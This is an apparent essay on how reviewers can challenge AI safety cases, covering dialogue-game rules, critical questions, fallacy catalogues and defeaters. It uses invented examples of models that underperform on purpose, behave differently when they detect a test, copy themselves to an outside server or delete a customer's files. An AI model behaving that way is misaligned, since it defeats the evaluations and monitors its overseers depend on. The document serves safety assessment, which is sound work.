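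Next, the developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real activity. In the template these are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Each set of tasks needs a threshold matching the skill of the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years' experience. By the template's definition, the system gives "uplift" only if it raises an attacker to a higher tier, so a system that let non-experts attack ten times as often at the same level of skill would pass. Goemans and colleagues list the scale and frequency of attacks among the topics for further research.

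Finally, the developer runs the tests and argues that they showed what the system can do. Low scores could result from careless testing or from a system that underperforms on purpose. The template therefore includes a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the testers did not underestimate the system.

### Two rounds of review

In the argument below, C1, C2 and C3 are the same claims as before, and C4 follows one of the template's risk models. The rest is invented, except for some doubts that come from the published work.

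- **C1.** Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **C2.** The system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards.
    - **C4.** The system cannot raise a technical non-expert to apprentice level at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - **E3.** Results of two sets of tasks, on which the system scored below the apprentice threshold.
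      - **A2 (assumption).** The testers got as much out of the system as a technical non-expert could.
      - **K1 (context).** The testers gave the system only basic tools.
  - **C3.** The system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.
    - **E4.** The developer's plans for monitoring the system's use and for taking it offline in an emergency.

The tables show which elements are in the store after each move. They leave out the links.

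| Initiation and first round | Store afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1–8. The developer puts forward the eight elements, and each move adds one. | C1, C2, C3, C4, E3, E4, A2, K1 |
| 9. The reviewer makes a challenge: "Why C3?" | No change |
| 10. The reviewer makes a resolution demand: "Please resolve A2 and K1." | No change |
| 11. The developer withdraws C3. | C1, C2, C4, E3, E4, A2, K1 |
| 12. The developer claims C5, that the company would detect any novel attack and take the system offline within seven days, and links E4 to it. | C1, C2, C4, C5, E3, E4, A2, K1 |
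| 13. The developer claims C6, that a technical non-expert could not build better tools than the testers used. | C1, C2, C4, C5, C6, E3, E4, A2, K1 |
| 14. The developer presents E5, an expert's estimate of what better tools would cost, in support of C6. | C1, C2, C4, C5, C6, E3, E4, E5, A2, K1 |

Move 9 exposes a gap in the template. C3 is the claim that there is no risk of novel attacks, but the evidence Goemans and colleagues propose for it is monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol. These all concern what the developer would do after a novel attack appeared, so they give no reason to think that one won't appear. The developer sensibly retreats to C5, which the plans in E4 can support. The seven-day limit comes from a hypothetical version of the argument by Barrett and colleagues.

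Move 10 concerns the tools. Extra software can greatly improve a model's performance, so testers who used only basic tools may have got less out of the system than an attacker could. The developer keeps both statements and adds C6 to reconcile them. The developer cannot then end the turn without giving evidence for C6.

| Second round | Store afterwards |
|---|---|
| 15. The reviewer makes a counter-argument to C6: a non-expert can download better tools that skilled people have built. | No change |
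| 16. The reviewer makes a counter-argument to C5: the company would hesitate to shut down a profitable product, so it would take longer than seven days. | No change |
| 17. The developer withdraws C6. | C1, C2, C4, C5, E3, E4, E5, A2, K1 |
| 18. The developer withdraws E5, which no longer supports anything. | C1, C2, C4, C5, E3, E4, A2, K1 |
| 19. The developer defends C5 with J1, a justification: the head of safety can order a shutdown without anyone's approval. | C1, C2, C4, C5, E3, E4, A2, K1, J1 |

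Goemans and colleagues themselves raise the doubt in move 16, noting that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They also note that harm could occur before monitoring can catch it.

The developer may now end the turn. All four of the reviewer's moves have legal replies, the diagram is connected, and every path of support ends in E3 or E4. Removing the unsupported C3 has improved the argument, but it is still poor. A2 and K1 conflict again because the claim that reconciled them has also been removed. J1 has no evidence behind it. C5 does not give C1 enough support, because an attack could do a great deal of damage in seven days. (Barrett and colleagues add a claim about the size of the loss, which they support with the record of past attacks.) A careful reviewer could raise these problems in a third round, but nothing in the rules would prompt one to.

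### What the rules let through

The simplest way to exploit SARM is to relabel a claim as an assumption. A reviewer can ask "why" about a claim but not about an assumption, and the path rule does not require evidence for assumptions. After move 9, the developer could have withdrawn C3 and put the same sentence back as an assumption attached to C1. The diagram would still have been legal, and the reviewer could no longer have challenged the sentence. A justification such as J1 works in much the same way, because it is a legal answer to "why" and the reviewer can't ask "why" about it in turn.

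This rule has some justification, since whoever made an assumption has already admitted that it lacks support, so asking for support seems pointless. A reviewer can also get around the rule by using a resolution demand to set an assumption against something else in the store, as in move 10. A yes–no question may work better. If the reviewer asks "Is it the case that J1?", the legal replies are to claim J1, to claim its opposite, or to withdraw it. On a strict reading, a developer who stands by J1 must therefore turn it into a claim, which needs evidence and which the reviewer can challenge in the next round. A persistent reviewer thus needs one extra round to close the loophole, but a less persistent one may never close it.

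The published template shows why asking "why" about an assumption would be useful. It splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones and assumes that these two categories cover everything. Goemans and colleagues' definitions leave a gap between the categories, although they consider the assumption logically true because they see the categories as opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and a novel one uses methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no attacker has yet used fits neither definition. The developer could fix this by rewording a definition, but only after someone notices the gap.

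Withdrawals cause a different problem because when the developer withdraws a claim, SARM removes it and its links but does not mark the elements that depended on it. The path rule catches some of the consequences. E5 lost its only connection at move 17, so the developer had to remove E5 or attach it elsewhere before ending the turn. If C2 had lost its only support, the developer would have had to find more.

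The rule does not detect when a conclusion loses one of several supports that it needs together. If the developer had withdrawn C3 and E4 and added nothing, the diagram would still have passed, because C1 would still have had a path through C2 to E3. The diagram would then have implied that a claim about conventional attacks is enough to establish that there is no unacceptable cyber risk of any kind.

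The rule also does not cover withdrawals that remove the answer to an earlier objection. C6 answered the resolution demand, but withdrawing C6 does not reopen the demand. Prakken's reply tree would reinstate it automatically. SARM does not calculate the status of moves, so the reviewer has to reread the exchange, notice that the demand no longer has an answer, and make it again.

The reviewer has almost no rules to follow. Because the reviewer has no commitment store, the proposer can't ask "Why?" about a counter-argument or point out that two counter-arguments contradict each other. At move 15, for example, the reviewer offered no evidence that better tools were available to download. The developer could have defended C6 but had no move to demand that evidence. The reviewer can also approve of an element in one round and attack it in the next.

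This lopsidedness is easier to defend in a safety review than in an ordinary debate, because the developer should bear the burden of proof and an unfair objection usually wastes time rather than reducing safety. But it makes the outcome harder to interpret. When both players have stores, a reader can see what they agreed on. In SARM, a reader can see what the developer claims and what the reviewer attacked, but can't tell whether the reviewer examined the remaining elements and found them sound or never looked at them.

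SARM also does less to prevent circular arguments than the games it borrows from. It lets the proposer answer a challenge with any claim, even one still under challenge. The path rule excludes a closed loop with no evidence in it, but two claims can still support each other in different words if one of them also has some weak evidence behind it. The designers planned a software agent that would look for conflicts and circular arguments. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) worked on detection in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, partly because manual reviews require expensive expertise.

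### Tests of the DiaSAR software

Researchers and students at the University of York built DiaSAR (Dialogue-based System Argument Review), a program for playing SARM. The proposer draws the argument and passes it to the reviewer, who gets an email. The reviewer right-clicks on an element to challenge, question or accept it. A symbol marks each objection on the diagram, such as an exclamation mark for a challenge, and disappears once the proposer replies. Accepted elements turn green and withdrawn ones turn red, although SARM's written rules include no move for accepting an element.

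The program went through three versions. Four safety engineers and two experts in human–computer interaction tried the first. Students then built a second version, and comments on it led to a third.

*Computer-assisted safety argument review* describes the tests of the third version in more detail. Two safety engineers each spent about an hour with the program, doing set tasks first as proposer and then as reviewer. Both finished without difficulty. One liked how clearly the program showed the state of the dialogue, and the other liked having a history of the exchanges. Two usability experts worked through five small tasks without being allowed to ask questions, then filled in a questionnaire. They gave the program an average score of 4.3 on a scale from 0 (very poor design) to 5 (perfect).

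These results suggest that people can learn to use the program, and the sessions produced useful criticism. Users asked for a warning when a withdrawal affects other elements and for reviews with several proposers and reviewers. The comment move exists because participants strongly suggested it.

None of the reported results measures whether reviewers found more flaws. The score of 4.3 comes from two people who were judging the interface. The engineers followed a script and played both roles, so nobody had to defend an argument against an opponent who wanted to refute it. A more informative test would give two groups of reviewers the same argument with planted faults, let one group use DiaSAR and the other write ordinary comments, and count the faults each group found. The designers planned a larger study, but it would test usability. They also acknowledge that good rules do not guarantee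 good objections, which depend largely on the players' skill.

### A game that changes the system

In SARM, the developer answers an objection by changing the argument, but in practice the best answer is often to change the system. *Risk assessment as an argumentation game*, by Prakken, Ionita and Wieringa, describes a game that allows this. A defender argues that a design meets a security requirement, and an attacker argues that it does not. The same team of assessors plays both roles in turn. Both roles exist to produce a better design, so the players aren't really trying to beat each other.

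The players share a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which consists of facts and rules. A typical rule is that if a customer enters a confidential PIN, the keypad receives a confidential PIN. Most of these rules are defeasible, meaning they hold unless there is good reason to think otherwise. Assumptions count as the weakest defeasible rules, and facts can't be attacked.

Either player may add facts and rules, and may declare that one rule is stronger than another. Only the defender may delete a rule, because only the defender is responsible for the design, but the defender may not delete rules that the attacker has used. After an attacker's move, no argument for the requirement may remain undefeated, and after a defender's move, exactly one must. The defender's reply must also defeat the attacker's argument without being defeated by it in return, so the attacker prevails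 if the two arguments defeat each other.

The example concerns a device on which shoppers enter a PIN to pay. The requirement is that the PIN stays confidential.

| Move | Change to the description | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The defender argues that customers keep their PINs secret, so the keypad receives a confidential PIN. | New assumption | Met |
| 2. The attacker argues that someone manipulates a customer into revealing the PIN. | New assumption and rule | Not met |
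| 3. The defender replies that no such manipulation succeeds. | New fact | Met |
| 4. The attacker returns to move 1 and argues that onlookers can see the keypad, since it has no cover. | New assumption and rule, which the attacker declares stronger than the defender's | Not met |
| 5. The defender adds a cover and argues that the keypad now receives a confidential PIN. | New fact; a new rule replaces the old one about the keypad | Met |

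Move 5 deletes a rule that the argument in move 1 relied on. In this game, an argument that uses a deleted rule is permanently excluded, so the defender has to present a new argument for the requirement. SARM has no such mechanism, so withdrawing C6 did not automatically affect whatever depended on it.

At move 5 the defender makes the device safer, but at move 3 the defender only states that customers won't fall for a trick. Because this statement goes into the description as a fact, the attacker can't dispute it. Prakken and colleagues present move 3 as a way of transferring responsibility to the customer. That may be a reasonable way to divide up the risk, but it doesn't make the trick any less likely to work. This is a more extreme version of SARM's problem with assumptions, since SARM at least lets a reviewer question them. Similarly, at move 4 the attacker can make a rule stronger just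 by declaring that it is. Prakken and colleagues assume that the players agree about such priorities, but mention another version of the logic in which players could argue about them.

The paper also includes a proof about what winning means. A dialogue is logically completed when neither player can legally move without changing the description. If an argument for the requirement is "in" at that point, it belongs to the grounded extension of all the arguments one can build from the description. A program can therefore keep track of the replies instead of recalculating everything after each move. The proof doesn't establish whether the description is accurate, and it holds for move 3 as much as for move 5. The only other evidence for the game is this one example. Prakken and colleagues wanted to see whether they could formalise risk assessment in this way, and they left software and the study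 of real assessments for later.

A developer of an AI system might often want to make a move like the fifth one. In the cyber dialogue, the developer could have answered the objection about downloadable tools by no longer offering the model to customers who connect it to outside software. That would be a real change, and C2 would have to change too, because it covers the system without safeguards.

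Retraining the model would be harder to represent. A cover on a keypad leaves the rest of the device unchanged, so the defender can delete one rule and keep the others. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the reason for retraining. The test results in E3 would then describe a model that the developer no longer plans to release, yet an argument from E3 would stay in because it uses no deleted rule. To prevent this, the description would need to record which model version produced each result, and the game would need a rule that removes earlier results whenever the model changes.

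## Questions that expose an unsupported claim

SARM lets a reviewer ask "why" about any claim, but a bare "why" doesn't tell the developer what is missing or give the reviewer a standard for judging the reply. The reviewer can ask more specific questions by recognising what type of argument the developer is using, because an argument from a test tends to fail in different ways from an argument from an expert's opinion.

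### Schemes and critical questions

An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that supports its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Douglas Walton gave each scheme a set of critical questions that test the typical weak points of such arguments. *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* (Godden and Walton, 2007) describes the usual account of how these questions work in a dialogue. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, so anyone who doubts it bears the burden of proof. Asking a critical question cancels the presumption and returns the burden to the proposer until they answer. The philosopher Robert Pinto objects that not every critical question has this effect, but his objection matters less in a safety review, where the developer should bear the burden anyway.

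Some argument schemes also appear on lists of fallacies. Appeal to authority is one example, yet people often have good reason to trust an expert. Critical questions help a reviewer tell reasonable appeals from bad ones. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) adds that authors can use schemes while they write, whereas a list of fallacies only helps once there is an argument to criticise.

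### Ten schemes from computer safety

Yuan and Kelly drew ten schemes from the literature on computer safety.

| Scheme | Form |
|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | The developer has dealt with every identified hazard, so the system is acceptably safe. |
| Functional decomposition | Every safety-related function is safe and no functions interact dangerously, so the system is acceptably safe. |
| Probabilistic fault tree analysis | A diagram tracing a hazard to its root causes gives it probability p, so its probability is p. |
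| Historical data | An event has occurred at a rate that a standard labels "improbable", so it is improbable in future. |
| Formal verification | A mathematical proof shows that the system conforms to its safety specification, so it does. |
| Verification testing | Tests show that the system meets its safety specification, so it does. |
| Validation testing | Tests under operating conditions show that the system is safe, so it is. |
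| Diverse forms of evidence | Several items of evidence each support a claim, so the claim is true. |
| Redundancy | The system has duplicates of a component, so the component is reliable. |
| Development process | The team followed a standard process for an activity, so it carried out the activity properly. |

Some of these are worth questioning even though they look obvious. "Tests show that the system is safe" is a different statement from "the system is safe", and the critical questions are about whether the first justifies the second.

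The scheme for arguing from historical data has five questions. Is the source credible? Does it agree with other sources? Does the number justify its label? Is the past a good guide to the future? Has anything changed? Yuan and Kelly apply them to the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006, whose safety case rated a fuel leak "Improbable" from past records. The inquiry found that the records might not include every minor leak and that maintenance staff thought leaks were far more frequent. Engineers had also modified the aircraft for in-flight refuelling.

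Yuan and Kelly suggest that asking these questions might have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but they illustrated most of the questions with criticisms the inquiry had already published, so the example doesn't show that a reviewer would have got the right answers before the accident.

### A claim based on testing

Suppose a developer gives a model 60 tasks that involve copying itself to an outside server, and it fails them all. The developer concludes, "The model failed our test, so it lacks the capability." This argument most closely fits the validation testing scheme, since there is no specification to check the model against. The scheme has three critical questions.

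1. **How accurately does the operational profile reflect the real use of the system?** The operational profile is the testers' picture of how people will use it. If each task had a limit of 20 minutes but customers will leave the model running for days, the test leaves out most of what matters. The developer could repeat the tasks with the time, tools and permissions that customers' systems will have.
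2. **Is the testing statistically significant?** A model that succeeded in 4% of independent attempts would still have about a 9% chance of failing 60 in a row, so the developer should replace "lacks the capability" with an upper limit on the success rate.
3. **Is the testing properly performed?** For a language model, this has to include whether the testers got the best performance out of it. The developer could train a copy of the model on similar tasks and show that the copy fails too. This would be good evidence that poor prompting did not cause the failures. It would be weaker evidence that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose, because such a model might also resist the training.

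Yuan and Kelly take many of their examples from an insulin pump, which can't detect a test and change its behavior in response. A reviewer of an AI system should therefore add a fourth question, "Would the system behave the same way if it didn't detect that this was a test?", instead of relying on the third to cover this.

The developer's claim also resembles the fallacy of arguing from ignorance, which treats a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. Graydon explains in *Formal Assurance Arguments* why arguments of this form can be sound. Someone who looks in her garage and sees no car can conclude that no car is there, and how confident she can be depends on how thoroughly she looked. The 60 failures are likewise some evidence that the capability is absent, but tests can miss a capability more easily than a person can miss a car in a garage.

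### A claim based on expert judgement

A developer can answer the question about proper testing by citing the testers' experience, as Yuan and Kelly suggest. But that answer is an argument from expert opinion, for which Walton gives six critical questions that are not tied to any of the ten safety schemes.

The table applies them to another invented claim: "A virologist who examined the model says that it wouldn't help a novice grow a dangerous virus, so it wouldn't."

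| Critical question | Possible gap | Answer that would close it |
|---|---|---|
| **Expertise:** How credible is she as an expert? | The safety case gives only her job title. | Her relevant research and laboratory experience |
| **Field:** Is she an expert in the field that the claim is in? | She knows viruses but has never taught novices. | A second opinion from someone who trains beginners |
| **Opinion:** What did she say that implies the claim? | She wrote only that some of the model's answers contained mistakes. | Her full report, or a claim no stronger than her words |
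| **Trustworthiness:** Is she personally reliable as a source? | The developer paid her and may hire her again. | A similar judgement from someone whom the developer neither chose nor paid |
| **Consistency:** Does the claim agree with what other experts say? | The developer asked three experts and quoted one. | All three opinions, with an explanation of any disagreement |
| **Backup evidence:** Does she base her opinion on evidence? | She read 20 conversations that the developer had selected. | A trial in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model |

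Godden and Walton argue that every critical question tests whether an argument's premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion or sufficient for it. The field and opinion questions test the premises that the person the developer cites is an expert in the right subject and said what the developer reports. The other four test whether those premises are enough to support the conclusion. Disagreement among experts casts doubt on the cited expert's reliability and may also be a reason to think the claim is false.

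The field question is probably the most useful one here, because the claim is as much about novices as about viruses, and a reviewer impressed by her credentials could easily overlook that.

### A claim based on analogy

An argument from analogy concludes that something true of one case is also true of another because the two are similar. Walton gives three critical questions for this kind of argument. Suppose a developer says, "Our new model is similar to the old one, which caused no serious incidents in six months, so the new one is safe to release on the same terms."

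1. **Do the two cases differ in ways that weaken the comparison?** The new model may work unattended for a day, whereas the old one only answered questions. The developer could restrict the new model to what the old one did or produce separate evidence about unattended work.
2. **Is the conclusion right in the first case?** Perhaps the old model caused no known incidents because nobody was looking for them. Monitoring records would help, especially if the developer had staged a few incidents to check that the monitors would notice.
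3. **Is there a third case, also similar to the first, that points to a different conclusion?** A competitor's model might have resembled the old one closely and still deleted a customer's files. The developer would have to identify what made the competitor's model dangerous and show that the new model doesn't share it.

The same weakness can come up under more than one scheme. In their 2016 paper on detecting fallacies, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 may have resulted from a faulty analogy in its safety case. Yuan and Kelly cite the same accident under redundancy, where one critical question is whether the designers built each duplicate differently. Ariane's backup software was a copy of the main software and behaved identically. A reviewer could ask the same question of any developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another.

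### A catalogue of fallacies

While critical questions start from a type of argument, a taxonomy of fallacies starts from the ways arguments go wrong. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) built one in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* after studying real safety cases. From eight public safety arguments, they chose three that people without specialist knowledge could analyse. Two of the researchers read each case independently, marked reasoning they thought faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

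| Safety case | Length of the part reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a whole | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The totals count a fault once if both reviewers found it, and they leave out one that the reviewers later decided was valid reasoning. The reviewers therefore had only 8 of the 45 faults in common. The overlap is small partly because the first case repeats one doubtful inference many times. Reviewer B marked every instance, while reviewer A marked only the first few. Counting that inference once would reduce the total for the first case from 29 to 15. But the reviewers also disagreed about substance. Each found two instances of misleading language in that case, and none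 matched.

One faulty passage in the first case contained the claim that there was enough direct evidence for the validity of the flight crew training design. Only one of the four premises was relevant to that claim. The other three were that the planners had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't show that the training would work. An AI developer would make the same mistake by supporting "our evaluation is valid" with "we have written an evaluation plan".

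Three cases, chosen partly because they were easy to analyse, can't show how common fallacies are in safety arguments generally. Both airspace cases were also preliminary. The study is better evidence that two careful readers can each miss much of what the other finds.

Greenwell and colleagues then went through five general lists of fallacies, removed the fallacies they thought unlikely in safety arguments, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33 fallacies in eight categories. The examples below are invented.

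| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument relies on its own conclusion or makes it true by definition. | "Safe" means "passed our safety tests". |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weak claim. | Forty pages on office security precede two lines on whether the safeguards work. |
| Fallacious appeals | The author cites an irrelevant authority, idea or comparison. | "Other companies release models after the same tests." |
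| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses probability or statistics. | A rough guess becomes "a 0.0137% annual risk". |
| Unsupported assertions | The author gives no evidence. | "We know of no other dangerous capabilities", when nobody has looked for any |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances but may not hold in general. | "The filter blocked three well-known attacks, so it blocks attacks." |
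| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks something that it needs. | "Each agent is safe alone, so they are safe together." |
| Linguistic fallacies | Unclear or shifting words mislead the reader. | "Harmful" means "illegal" in one claim and "dangerous" in another. |

A reviewer can pick the categories that fit an argument without learning all 33 fallacies. But the researchers left out some faults that could matter in a dialogue. They assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception, and they dropped fallacies of refutation because refutations seldom appear in safety cases. Reviewers in a dialogue game refute claims constantly, though, and one who attacks a distorted version of the developer's claim commits the straw man fallacy, which is not among the 33.

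### What software can detect

A program that treats each box in a GSN diagram as a block of text can check how the boxes connect but not their content. Yuan and colleagues therefore proposed translating the claims into formal logic. They took an initial vocabulary from the whole-airspace case and wrote claims in forms such as isSafe(system(x)), meaning "system x is safe". They also described ways to detect six fallacies: improper authority, misleading language, faulty analogy, circular argument, fallacious composition, and confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions.

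To detect fallacious composition, the program looks for an argument that a system is safe because its parts are safe, and reports a fallacy if it can't find a statement that the parts don't interact. In an argument by analogy, it looks for a statement that the differences between the two systems are minor. A database of who is competent in which field would let it check appeals to authority.

A developer could satisfy the analogy rule just by adding "the differences are minor", whether or not this is true. The rule would still be useful, because the reviewer would have an explicit claim to challenge. Translation into logic is a bigger problem, because two claims that use the same ambiguous word become distinct only if the translator notices the ambiguity.

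The six fallacies also overlap only to a limited extent with the faults the earlier study found. Two of them, misleading language and fallacious composition, account for 12 of its 45 faults, and the other four don't appear in its tallies. The most common fault, using the wrong reasons, accounts for 16, and Yuan and colleagues left it for future work. They acknowledged that they had not adequately evaluated their method, and suggested running it on the cases that Greenwell and colleagues had studied to see whether it found the same faults.

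A program can find some faults from an argument's structure alone, even if meaningless symbols replace every sentence. These faults include a claim that supports itself, a claim and its exact negation in the same argument, and a claim with no evidence beneath it. Graydon lists eight formal fallacies that a machine can catch, including begging the question and incompatible premises.

Graydon gives an example of a faulty argument that a machine can't catch: banks are next to rivers, the Desert Bank is a bank, and therefore the Desert Bank is next to a river. A program accepts the argument because its logical form is valid, even though "bank" changes meaning partway through. An AI safety case could contain the same fault if "aligned" meant "follows instructions" in the test results and "has no harmful goals" in the conclusion. Graydon also examined 20 papers that proposed making assurance arguments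 more formal, and found no substantial evidence in any of them that doing so helped.

Finding other faults requires knowledge of the system as well as the language. In the cyber dialogue, the reviewer saw a conflict between the developer's statements about the testers' basic tools and about how much the testers got out of the system. These statements are not negations of each other, so a program that checks only structure would miss the conflict.

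*Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03* criticises the same European safety case, which supports flying aircraft closer together. It argues that the case shows, at most, that the plan meets its safety target without ACAS, the onboard system that warns pilots of possible collisions. This doesn't show that the plan meets the target with ACAS in use. To raise this objection, a reviewer has to know about ACAS and realise that it could change the risk.

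### The trouble with checklists

Critical questions can become routine. Reviewers may ask them without much thought, developers may prepare stock answers, and both sides may feel that the review is complete when they reach the end of the list, even though a new hazard could remain undetected.

Yuan and Kelly describe a 1993 accident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, touching down on one wheel instead of two. A safety feature that prevented braking in the air kept the brakes from working for about nine seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway. The scheme for arguments from hazard avoidance already includes the right question, "How complete is the list of identified hazards?" But Yuan and Kelly say that a developer can answer it by citing engineers' experience and standard methods of hazard analysis. The A320's designers could presumably have given that answer, and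 nothing in the question would have made anyone think of a landing on one wheel.

Godden and Walton accept that critical questions cover only the common ways a type of argument fails, so an argument can pass all of them and still be bad. The best defence of a list is that it sets a minimum. A developer who can't say whether the test conditions resembled real use has a serious gap in the argument, and a reviewer shouldn't need special insight to find it. Greenwell's two reviewers found few of the same faults, which suggests that even knowledgeable people overlook faults when they work without a common list.

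Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether the taxonomy helps reviewers. Students and engineers would look for fallacious arguments, some with the taxonomy and some without. Such trials should also include faults that aren't in the taxonomy, because reviewers who rely on it might find more of the listed faults and fewer of the others. In the meantime, reviewers could write down their own objections before they read the taxonomy.

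## Recording doubts and deciding when they are answered

An objection can get lost after a reviewer makes it. In the cyber dialogue, the developer withdrew the answer to an objection, but SARM had no rule for reopening it. Other methods attach each doubt to the part of the argument it applies to and keep the doubt there until someone resolves it.

### Three kinds of defeater

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters, which are specific doubts about an argument, by what they attack. The examples here return to the claim that a model can't copy itself to an outside server. The evidence for this claim is that the model failed 60 test tasks.

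| Defeater | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In an unrelated trial, the model copied itself to another server. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The 60 results come from an earlier version of the model. |
| Undercutting | The inference from the evidence to the claim | The model had 20 minutes for each task, but customers will leave it running for days. |

Each of these doubts needs a different repair. If the results come from an old version, the developer can run the same tasks again. That wouldn't help with the time limit, and no further testing will help if the model did copy itself.

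Engineers use "rebut" and "undercut" inconsistently. Hawkins counts both attacks on the evidence and attacks on the inference as undercutting. The Safety-Critical Systems Club says that a challenge "rebuts" if it comes with its own supporting argument and "undercuts" if it only cites a new fact, whichever part of the argument it attacks. Reviewers should therefore state which part a challenge attacks instead of relying on the label.

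### What happens to a doubt

Assurance 2.0 has the most explicit rules for tracking a doubt until it is resolved. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A doubt can start as vaguely as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone resolves it, the claim it affects is unsupported, however good the other evidence is. Every claim that depends on that one is also unsupported, up to the top of the argument.

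C5 is the claim that the company would detect any novel cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Barrett and colleagues support a similar claim by allowing one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the system down. They also record a doubt about the one-day detection limit, because attackers have sometimes kept new methods hidden for weeks. As soon as a reviewer enters this doubt, C5 becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, C1.

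The developer may be able to refute the doubt, perhaps by showing that the hidden attacks all hit networks that nobody was monitoring and that the company's monitors caught 30 realistic staged attacks within a day. C5 then regains its earlier status. The refuted doubt stays in the record as a comment, so that the next person with the same worry can see the answer.

If the investigation instead upholds the doubt, the developer has to change the argument or the system. Barrett and colleagues suggest making the system less able to produce novel attacks and then collecting new evidence. Even then, C5 is unsupported rather than disproved, because slow detection in the past doesn't prove that detection will be slow this time.

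The remaining option is to accept the doubt as a residual doubt. The developer must then explain in the safety case why the risk is tolerable, given how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. This is difficult here because the developer relied on monitoring to cover attacks that nobody has thought of and so nobody can test for. Accepting a doubt about the monitoring means estimating the risk from those attacks. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to recur with frontier AI and suggest emphasizing resilience more, but they don't work out what an argument based on resilience would look like.

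These rules put the burden of proof on the developer, because a doubt that nobody can settle leaves the claim unsupported. They also let a challenger hold up a release with one vague sentence, so somebody must have the authority to dismiss frivolous doubts. Accepting doubts needs at least as much control. When the software for Assurance 2.0 works out which claims hold, it gives an accepted residual doubt the value "false", as if the developer had refuted it. A developer could therefore clear every doubt in the diagram by accepting it. The written justifications would reveal this only if someone read them, so a person outside the developer's team should approve each justification.

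### Challenges in GSN

Version 3 of GSN, from 2021, lets a reviewer draw challenges on the safety argument. A challenge is a dashed line with an open arrowhead pointing to its target. The line starts at either a solution that cites counter-evidence or a goal that states a counter-claim. A counter-claim needs its own evidence before the challenge is complete. A cross over an element or a link marks it as defeated.

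For example, a reviewer could draw a solution containing the record of the trial in which the model copied itself, and draw an arrow from it to the developer's goal. The objection about the 20-minute limit should target the link between the test results and the goal, because the results are accurate. The Safety-Critical Systems Club warns that reviewers can easily challenge sound evidence when the fault is in how the author uses it. If several goals jointly support another, the reviewer can't challenge just one of the links and has to insert a strategy that describes the whole inference, then challenge that strategy.

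The developer can dispute the reviewer's challenge. If the trial record is about a different model, the cross moves from the goal to the reviewer's evidence and its arrow.

In GSN, a reviewer can challenge any element, including assumptions and justifications, so relabelling a claim as an assumption doesn't protect it as it does in SARM. GSN has no symbol for simply asking "why", though, so the reviewer would have to turn the question into a counter-claim such as "nobody has given evidence for this assumption".

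Under GSN, experts judge how far a defeat spreads. In the Safety-Critical Systems Club's worked example, a challenge defeats the inference from two goals to a third. The experts still consider the third goal true, so it gets no cross, even though it has lost its support and someone must find new support before the argument is final. This is a reasonable working method, but a hurried reader would assume that the unmarked goal was supported. The standard also allows different conventions about when a challenge succeeds. Under one, a challenge defeats its target as soon as someone draws it, while another requires people to investigate the challenge first. The two sides need to agree on a convention, or they will read the same diagram differently.

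### Eliminative argumentation

In eliminative argumentation, the author lists reasons to doubt a claim and tries to remove them. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as "absence of doubt". On this view, a successful test matters only because of the doubts it removes. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the software company BlackBerry QNX added the method to GSN and asks its engineers to argue that their system is unsafe, so that confirmation bias helps them find faults. This is the company's own account, and it shows that engineers can use the method commercially, but not that the method helps them find more faults.

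Goodenough and colleagues use the example of a claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and logs that contain no user errors. They raise six specific doubts about this argument.

| Doubt | Removed? |
|---|---|
| The experts reviewed an old design. | Yes |
| The review process was deficient. | Yes |
| The logs are inaccurate. | Yes |
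| There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. | Yes |
| The users in the trials were atypical. | No |
| The conditions of use were atypical. | No |

If four of the six doubts about a claim have been answered, the result is written as 4|6 and read as "four out of six". It isn't a fraction, and it doesn't mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true. Only the most specific doubts count, so a general worry that has been split into several particular ones isn't counted again.

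The count depends heavily on who made the list. If nobody had thought of atypical users or conditions, the same evidence would have produced 4|4, which Goodenough and colleagues call total confidence, so a team can score worse for being more imaginative. An author could also add 100 trivial doubts, remove them all and report 104|106. Goodenough and colleagues reply that the number of doubts remaining matters more than the total. Their reply deals with padding, but not with doubts that nobody raised. The count also treats every doubt as equally serious. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that other authors have also described limitations of using such counts to measure confidence.

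The list of doubts is more useful than the count. A reader of an AI safety case would want to know the two that remain here, which are that testers may differ from real attackers and that test conditions may differ from real use.

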